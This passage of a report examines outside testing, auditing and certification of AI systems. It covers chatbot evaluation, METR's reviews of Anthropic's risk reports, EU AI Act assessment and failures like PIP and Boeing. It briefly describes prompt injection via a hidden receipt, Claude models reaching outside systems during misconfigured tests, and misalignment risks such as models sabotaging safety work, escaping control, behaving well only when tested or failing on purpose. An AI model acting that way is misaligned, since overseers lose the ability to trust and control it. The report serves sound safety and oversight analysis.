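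Favarò and colleagues respond to Leveson differently, hoping that publishing Waymo's method will counter the belief that only favourable information gets into a safety case. This is not very convincing, because a sound method can still produce a one-sided case and Waymo's case remains private. Recording doubts is a better reply, but people writing a safety case tend to think of doubts they can answer. Someone who gains from finding a flaw should write at least some of the doubts, and should have access to the evidence and the power to delay a release.

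## Outside testing of general-purpose AI

A large language model has no single task, unlike a ship's look-out camera, which finds objects on the water, or a sepsis alarm, which picks out patients at risk. Depending on the text it receives, it may answer a customer, summarise a medical report or write a program. Bureau Veritas leaves language models out of its guidance note, but other outside organisations assess them. Specialist companies test individual applications, such as an insurer's chatbot. A few research organisations review what developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, claim about catastrophic risks.

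### The four evaluations applied to a chatbot

Suppose a travel insurer runs a chatbot that answers questions about its policies, using a language model rented from another company. The model generates its answers in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one partly at random.

Data coverage evaluation needs a list of operating conditions, and here the list is open-ended. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token questions. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to list. The insurer can divide the questions it expects into 600 cells, using 40 policy topics, five languages and three types of customer, and check that its test questions cover them. But one cell may contain both "Does my policy cover missed flights?" and "taxi broke down, plane's gone, what now", and the chatbot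 might handle only the first. Customers will also ask for things it should decline to give, such as medical advice, so the test needs those questions too.

The insurer usually can't inspect the model's training data, so it can't check whether the data are balanced or include the test questions. If the model was trained on the test questions, a good score may show only that it has memorised the answers. Testers can guard against this by writing new questions and keeping them private. They can also examine the data the insurer does control, namely the policy documents the chatbot looks up and the questions real customers have asked.

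Some answers in an integrity evaluation are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. For example, if a policy covers missed connections only after a four-hour delay, "Yes, usually" may or may not count as an error. Testers need written marking rules, and experts may disagree about them. Random variation in the answers adds to the work. A chatbot that gets a question wrong 5% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of answering it correctly ten times in a row. Asking 100 questions ten times each is also less informative than asking 1,000 different questions, because some questions are much harder than others.

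When there is no agreed right answer, developers often compare the system with whatever it replaces. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the human or automated systems used for comparison were often never certified. If call-centre staff mislead 6% of customers and the chatbot that replaces them misleads 4%, the chatbot is better on average, but nobody decided that 6% was acceptable.

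Adversarial testing of general-purpose AI uses attacks much like those on face recognition, but the attacker needs only text. That text can come from someone other than the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read, such as a receipt attached to a claim. Testers again report the share of attacks that succeed within a stated budget.

Models that can use software tools may also cause harm during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which its Claude models got into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Testers therefore have to check the test environment as carefully as the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines a separate case, reports that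 Britain's AI Security Institute no longer allows internet access by default in its security tests.

Continuous assurance is difficult because the insurer does not control the model. Lee and colleagues note that suppliers may update a model without notice, so the owner of an application cannot assume that the version it tested is the one in use. An update can also introduce errors without changing the average score. The chatbot could answer 480 of 500 test questions correctly both before and after an update, yet now give customers wrong answers to 15 questions that it had answered correctly in earlier tests. The insurer should therefore compare results question by question and keep using a fixed version of the model if the supplier offers one.

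### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 Singapore began a trial of outside testing for applications that use generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images or other content. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised the trial with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. IMDA says they paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI. The applications came from ten industries, including finance, healthcare, human resources and the public sector, as TechNode Global reports, and the participants came from nine countries or territories.

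The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists five ground rules:

- The application uses at least one language model, or a model that also handles other media such as images.
- It is in use or about to be, so prototypes don't qualify.
- The exercise consists of technical tests and does not check compliance with procedures.
- The tests cover the whole application and not just the model underneath.
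- The tester is a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

The third rule is the opposite of conventional software certification, which relies mostly on process evidence. The rule suits applications like the insurer's chatbot, because the insurer has no record of how the model was developed. But it also limits the evidence to what the tests happen to reveal.

The foundation gives two reasons for testing the application. One is context, since a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk. The other is complexity, since the insurer's chatbot has to find the customer's record, select the right policy clause and interpret it. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed 91% of the time (0.97³). A test of the language model alone would cover only the last step.

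The organisers published their findings and 17 case studies in May 2025. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, they concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. They also produced a starter kit of voluntary testing guidelines. The pilot was meant to contribute to future standards and perhaps accreditation schemes, so the testers did not yet have a standard to certify against.

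A permanent successor opened on 7 July 2025. It still matches companies with testers, according to the OECD's entry on the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), last updated in May. Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* mentions a further trial with Google for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Testers have to judge an agent's whole series of actions, so the need for expert labour will probably grow.

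### Models as judges

Experts cannot read every answer in a large test, so testers often have a second language model mark the answers. This judge receives the question, the answer, the marking rules and, if possible, the correct information, and returns a grade. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 answers from the insurer's chatbot to examine the risk that it misleads customers about their cover, and the judge flags 80 as misleading.

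The judge makes mistakes too. Let s be the share of misleading answers that it flags and f the share of acceptable answers that it flags wrongly. If E is the true share of misleading answers, the judge flags a share

q = sE + f(1 − E), so E = (q − f) / (s − f).

To estimate s and f, experts mark a sample of answers without seeing the judge's grades. If s is 80% and f is 5%, then E = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 4%, half of the 8% that the judge flagged. The correction is sensitive to f. If the 5% came from 15 wrongly flagged answers out of 300, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5% to 7.5%, and E could be from 0.7% to 7%. When errors are rare, it is better for experts to read all 80 flagged answers and a random sample of the other 920.

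Testers sometimes report only how often the judge agrees with the experts, which can mislead. With these figures, the judge would correctly flag 32 of the 40 misleading answers and wrongly flag 48 of the 960 acceptable ones, so it would agree with the experts in 94.4% of cases. A judge that never flagged anything would agree in 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

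κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It gives about 0.51 for the first judge and 0 for the useless one. These scores can be compared with the experts' agreement with each other, because a judge can hardly be expected to match experts better than they match one another.

Judges also have biases that a random sample may not reveal. They tend to score longer answers higher and, when comparing two answers, may choose one because of its position. Testers can detect the effect of position by swapping the order. Errors that the judge shares with the chatbot are harder to find. If both use the same model, both may misread the same policy clause, much as two programs written by different teams can fail on the same difficult part of a problem.

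After the misconfigured security tests, Anthropic used a judge to search about 481 million transcripts for further incidents. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the search. Finding all four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that finds only 47% of such incidents.

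### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The insurer wants to know how often its chatbot is wrong, whereas the concern with frontier models is events that have never happened. Developers and outside researchers worry about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In the worst case, a capable model used inside the company that built it might sabotage safety work or escape human control.

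Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers this danger together with automated research and development (R&D) and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part resembles a safety case, with eight main claims:

| | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely |
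| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claim 3 |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered the threats sufficiently |
| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately builds in misalignment is low |

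Claim 1 is what safety researchers call an inability argument, meaning that the model could not do much harm unnoticed, whatever it might aim to do. The later claims concern the model's aims and the safeguards around it. None of the claims would meet ISO's definition of a claim, because "low" and "unlikely" don't set a limit that evidence could show has been exceeded. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, have numerical limits to work toward.

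Anthropic supports claim 3 with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained these models, and tests of the models themselves. It describes the result of each as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" and the combined result as "very unlikely". Combining them this way works only if the lines of evidence are at least partly independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and each of two checks would miss the problem half the time. Two clean results reduce the chance to 2.7% if the checks are independent, but only to 5.3% if the same kind of misalignment escapes both.

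A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could cause this kind of overlap. Anthropic lists this possibility, which it calls evaluation awareness, among the limitations of its argument. Lee and colleagues say more generally that safety cases are difficult for language models because developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it.

### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only the company's internal version of the report, and they call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

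METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

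This ordering makes sense given what an outsider can check. METR runs its own capability tests, and if a model fails a difficult task after serious attempts to get its best performance, that is fairly direct evidence of a limit (unless the model is failing on purpose). Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about a model's aims, since a misaligned model that recognises the test would look the same as a well-aligned one. METR depended on Anthropic's description of the safeguards. However, an argument based on limited capabilities stops holding as models improve. If a successor could do serious harm unnoticed, METR's agreement about the July models would be of little use in judging the successor.

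METR has reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's reports, the risk from models that automate R&D:

| Published | Section reviewed | What METR could see | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated R&D, February report | The report and some further non-public material | Risk very low, but the evidence in the report is inadequate to show it |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Risk low, but the report is far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
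| November 2026 | Automated R&D, August report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

Anthropic's report relied partly on a survey about how its models were being used internally. In its May review, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

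By November METR had much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026). With this access, METR could question in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) whether Anthropic was right that its models remained below the early-warning threshold.

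But better access made the published evidence harder to judge. Alongside the review, METR published its own study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement where a second opinion would be most useful.

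One partial remedy is to have the reviewer assess the redactions too, so that readers at least know whether an outsider considered them reasonable. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned an earlier model, METR read the unredacted text, received answers to more than two dozen questions and judged the redactions against four criteria.

METR has worked with companies besides Anthropic. Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

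### Four levels of audit

A reader of these reviews has to work out from the small print how much METR saw each time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would make this clear:

| Level | What the auditors rely on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, with limited testing of particular systems | The best existing practice in January 2026; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
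| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer unchecked statements; covers risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions; covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher assurance levels and when the audit's scope is wider. This can include access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors might read sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise material that no outsider may see. The summariser would then need checking in the same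 way as a judge. The Decoder describes AAL-4 as "treaty-grade", which suggests it would likely be used for agreements about AI between countries that distrust each other, since they would need that much evidence to rely on one.

On this scale, METR's October review is AAL-1 at best. The November work is closer to AAL-2 in its level of access, but it covers only one kind of risk, while an AAL-2 assessment covers the whole company.

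AALs grade the rigour of an audit, whereas the similarly named levels in conventional certification, such as SILs and DALs, grade the rigour of development. A company with terrible safety practices could undergo an AAL-3 audit, which would show with high confidence that the practices were terrible. A buyer or regulator would therefore have to look at the findings as well as the level.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. METR's October verdict, for example, could lapse once a new model passed a stated capability test. Some of the proposal's many authors have an interest in it, because they work for METR or other organisations that test or audit AI. That is no reason to reject the levels, but AI companies and governments should have a say in setting the boundaries between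 them.

### Are these reviews an early form of certification?

These reviews are arguably an early form of certification because they already have many of its parts. The developer makes claims and presents evidence, an outside organisation examines them, and the public can read the verdict. The FAA is also starting on machine learning before its rules are complete, and METR's objections to Anthropic's survey could help developers and evaluators learn what evidence is sufficient. The reviews seem to have some effect, if Anthropic revised its February report as METR expected.

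Outside testing of general-purpose AI mainly lacks agreed criteria for how much risk of misalignment is acceptable and how to measure it. Anthropic writes its own thresholds, and its August report lists changes to two of them, for automated R&D and for chemical and biological weapons. There may be good reasons for the changes, but in conventional certification an applicant cannot change the criteria on its own.

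In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that talk of auditing and verification is premature because the companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should work more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that other researchers could check the evaluators as well as the companies. The November redactions show how hard it will be to publish that evidence.

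Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

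The ties are a fair concern, although three critical reviews in a row are some evidence that METR does not go easy on Anthropic. METR's lack of authority is harder to answer. Each time, METR agreed that the risk was low but found fault with Anthropic's argument, and its agreement rested partly on evidence from outside that argument. A certification body would withhold the certificate until the applicant had fixed the argument, even if its own assessors believed the product was safe. METR can only publish its criticism, and the models stay in use.

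For now, these reviews are better described as independent assessments than as certification. A government could fairly quickly pass a law that guarantees access and grants the power to refuse approval. Agreed criteria will probably take longer, because they depend on methods for detecting misalignment that researchers do not yet have.

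## Who may assure an AI system, and who checks the assurers

Nobody licensed METR to review Anthropic's reports. Any company may call itself an AI assurer, and customers have few ways to tell whether it is careful. Britain and the European Union are trying to change this, though neither has a complete system yet. Britain wants to improve the assurers and leave hiring them to the market, while the EU sets legal duties for products and requires approved assessors to check some of those products.

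### Britain's assurance market

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees. It estimates that their gross value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) was £1.01 billion in 2024, and projects £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI.

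The projection requires growth of 30% a year for eleven years. The roadmap draws on an economic analysis by DSIT but does not explain the method. In November 2024 the government projected about £6.5 billion for 2035, so the projection almost tripled in ten months. The £1.01 billion is also a poor measure of independent checking, because third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

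The roadmap names four obstacles:

- **Quality.** Customers can't judge the services on offer. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues them.
- **Skills.** An auditor needs to know about machine learning, law, standards and the client's industry. Firms mostly train their own staff because few courses are of practical use.
- **Access to information.** Clients hold back training data and models to protect trade secrets, or don't know what an assurer needs.
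- **Innovation.** Assurers see little of how developers build new systems, so they struggle to design tests for them.

The government considered three ways to raise quality:

| What earns the quality mark | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| People | A register of qualified AI auditors | Nobody has agreed which skills they need |
| Methods | A certified procedure for bias audits | Slow and costly, and may fix a method in place while better ones are emerging |
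| Firms | UKAS accredits an assurance company | Few standards exist to accredit it against |

It prefers to start with people, probably auditors, because a qualified person can adapt as methods change. But few of the failures in earlier sections happened because people lacked qualifications. The engineers who built the SMIRK pedestrian detector were specialists, and their averages still hid the guard's errors on the road worker. A method that required separate results for each type of pedestrian would have exposed those errors. Certified methods could already work for narrow tasks with an established standard, such as testing face recognition with masks.

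A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, started work on building the profession in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists its tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurers need from clients. According to techUK's *One year on*, all three were under way a year after the roadmap, and the National Physical Laboratory was leading a new Centre for AI Measurement. Auditors are supposed to be certified once the code, framework and map exist, so customers cannot yet hire an auditor certified under the scheme.

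### Which systems the maker may assess alone

Unlike Britain's roadmap, which leaves product certification aside, the EU's AI Act starts with products. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must show that it meets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For some systems, a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, must take part in the assessment.

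The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties. The position is now as follows:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI for recruitment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and courts | The maker alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The maker alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
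| AI as a safety component of medical devices, lifts, toys and some other products, or as such a product itself | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Whoever the Machinery Regulation requires | 2 August 2028 for the new AI requirements |

Software that ranks job applicants therefore needs only a first-party assessment, however many people it affects. The European Commission may change this, but it must consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity, according to the copy of the Act on the legal website Springlex. AI in aircraft, cars and ships' equipment stays under the law of those industries. A bank's selfie check is not on the list, because the Act exempts systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

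Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a system that conforms to them meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. These standards matter because the Act sets no figures. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but leaves standards bodies, makers and assessors to decide what is appropriate for a particular system, such as a sepsis alarm.

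### A sepsis alarm and its notified body

Suppose a company wants to sell a sepsis alarm like Epic's to European hospitals in late 2028. The procedure would run roughly like this:

1. The maker classifies the product. Software that guides treatment is a medical device, and because a missed case could seriously harm a patient, medical law requires a notified body. This also makes the alarm high-risk under the AI Act.
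2. It looks for a notified body with the right designation. The 2026 amendments introduced codes for this. The alarm would need AIP 0111 for medical devices and AIH 0201 for AI that processes structured data, such as blood results.
3. It writes the technical documentation and tests the alarm. The medical and AI requirements go through one combined assessment.
4. The notified body audits the maker's quality management system and examines the documentation. It may have full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them. If the maker's tests do not satisfy it, the body must run its own. It may inspect the model and its parameters only when every other reasonable means has failed.
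5. If the product passes, the body issues a certificate for up to five years. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.
6. The maker monitors the alarm in use, and the notified body returns for periodic audits.

Access to the data in step 4 is the most valuable part of the procedure. An assessor who looked at the labels could have caught the flaw in how Epic dated the onset of sepsis. But the assessor would have to think to check this, and the procedure doesn't require a trial at each hospital that buys the alarm.

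Retraining requires a new assessment if it is a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the maker did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Extending the sepsis alarm from adults to children would qualify. For a system that keeps learning in service, changes that the maker determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's change control plan, and an outside body would likewise see the plan for a sepsis alarm first, whereas a maker of recruitment software approves its own plan.

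A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the duties apply can also keep selling that model without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch before August 2028 and then avoid improvements. The European Union does not specify whether yearly retraining counts as a significant design change.

This procedure may never apply to the alarm. The EU is also reforming its law on medical devices, and TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned in September that the reform could take such devices out of the AI Act's direct scope. The association represents Germany's testing companies, which would lose work as a result, but its concern about fewer independent checks is reasonable given what independent researchers found in the Epic model.

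### Missing standards and missing assessors

The Commission asked for harmonised standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed the deadlines of April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems, and the rest are still in development. These companies therefore do not yet have a harmonised standard for showing that their data are representative or their models accurate enough.

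Notified bodies are late too. After the political agreement on the amendments in May 2026, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, said that designation might not begin until early 2027. If so, none has yet been designated under the AI Act. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported an earlier warning from the association that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI. Member states are partly responsible for the delay. They should have named their authorities by August 2025, but Germany's law naming its own took effect only on 29 July 2026, according to the regulator it appointed (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

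The shortage of harmonised standards makes the shortage of notified bodies worse. Makers of biometric systems can assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards, and some product laws allow self-assessment on a similar condition. Without standards, more makers need a notified body, and each assessment takes longer because the assessor has no agreed test to follow.

As a stopgap, the amendments let bodies already designated for medical devices and similar products assess AI in those products if an authority has checked their independence and their competence in AI. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The introduction to the amending law describes this as a power lasting 18 months from July 2026. If so, it would expire six months before the duties for medical devices begin, and a body still waiting for its designation could not assess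 the sepsis alarm. But the binding text sets only a deadline for applying, so it could be read as letting bodies continue assessing while they wait.

### The blade camera under the Machinery Regulation

A camera that stops a blade when a hand comes near falls under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Makers may assess many kinds of machine themselves, but they need a notified body for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", even if they follow every standard. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and range of movement, and its maker must be able to correct it at any time. The safety software must record data on its decisions and keep them for a year, so that the maker can show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies.

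The regulation does not define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only models that keep learning in service, so the camera's maker could avoid the notified body by fixing the parameters before sale. On a broad reading, it covers any behaviour a model acquired through training. The broad reading fits the risk better, because an assessor cannot trace a fixed model's parameters to written requirements any more easily than those of a model that is still learning.

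In July 2026 the European Union took machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must instead add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the first eighteen months, a notified body may therefore have to assess the camera without detailed legal requirements on training data.

### Certified companies and certified products

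Customers are more likely to see a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 than one for an AI product. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks it uses to govern its AI. In September 2025 UKAS was close to accrediting a first group of seven bodies, including BSI and LRQA, to certify companies against the standard, and 12 more had applied.

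Suppose the supplier of the travel insurer's chatbot holds such a certificate. The supplier's rules require staff to test every release and to investigate if more than 10% of answers are wrong. An auditor samples the records and finds that staff do this. The certificate would still be correct if the chatbot gave wrong answers 9% of the time. The insurer may therefore infer that the supplier had a working process for finding and handling problems at the time of the audit, but not that the chatbot is accurate. It should also read the certificate's scope, which might cover only one department.

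A product certificate would support a different conclusion, for example that version 3.2 answered at least 96% of a stated set of questions correctly. The insurer would learn more about the chatbot it is buying, but nothing about version 3.3 or about questions unlike those in the test. For a product that changes every month, the management certificate may stay relevant longer. The AI Act sensibly requires notified bodies to look at both the company's quality system and the product's documentation.

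### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

The assessed company usually chooses and pays its assessor. An assessor who is too strict may lose the client, and conventional certification has had this problem for decades.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, and TÜV had approved the company's quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit, and never inspected business records or had an implant tested. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

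Patients also sued TÜV Rheinland. The Court of Justice held that, under the rules of the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. It left national law to determine whether a body that failed in its duties owed patients compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Elisabeth Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

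Payment may have contributed to the failure even though PIP deceived its assessor, because an assessor with no commercial reason to please the company would have found it easier to arrive unannounced and ask for invoices. A dishonest maker of an AI system could remove difficult cases from the test data before the notified body sees them, much as PIP could prepare for an announced visit. Assessors can guard against this by collecting some test data themselves and by testing a copy of the software taken from a customer.

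### Boeing's own certifiers

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, who acted on the regulator's behalf.

The US House transport committee's report, published in September 2020, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by the company's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but found no evidence that they had told the agency.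 In a 2016 survey of such employees, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

These employees were qualified engineers who understood the aircraft better than most outsiders could. Britain's plan to certify auditors' skills would not have helped them, because they lacked independence. Delegation is still useful because the FAA cannot employ enough specialists to check every design itself. AI regulators will face the same shortage of specialists and the same temptation to rely on developers' staff.

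### Which remedies work

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 industrial plants and published it in 2013. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its auditor. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors a bonus for accuracy.

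Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not establish how much each change contributed.

The method would work well for some kinds of AI assurance, because a second laboratory can test a face recognition system again with the same masks, or run a sepsis alarm on the same records. It would be harder to use in reviews of misalignment in frontier models, where researchers have no agreed measurement to repeat. Random assignment also requires a pool of competent assessors, which neither Britain nor the EU has yet.

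Europe and the United States chose other remedies after their own failures. EU medical law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act provides for periodic audits and optional extra tests but has no similar rule on unannounced visits, so makers of biometric systems will face weaker oversight than makers of implants. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the company employees who act on the agency's behalf and banned companies from interfering with them. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that managers could still influence these employees' pay, which suggests that rules on independence are hard to enforce while the company remains the employer.

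Liability would give assessors a financial reason to be careful. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry insurance, but it does not settle when they must compensate an injured person, so national courts could again reach different answers. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software but are directed at makers, importers and sellers. Strict liability for assessors might drive some of them out of a market that already has too few. It seems better to make an assessor liable only if it ignored warning signs or skipped a check that the procedure required. Courts can apply such a rule only if the procedure lists the checks, which is another reason the missing standards matter.
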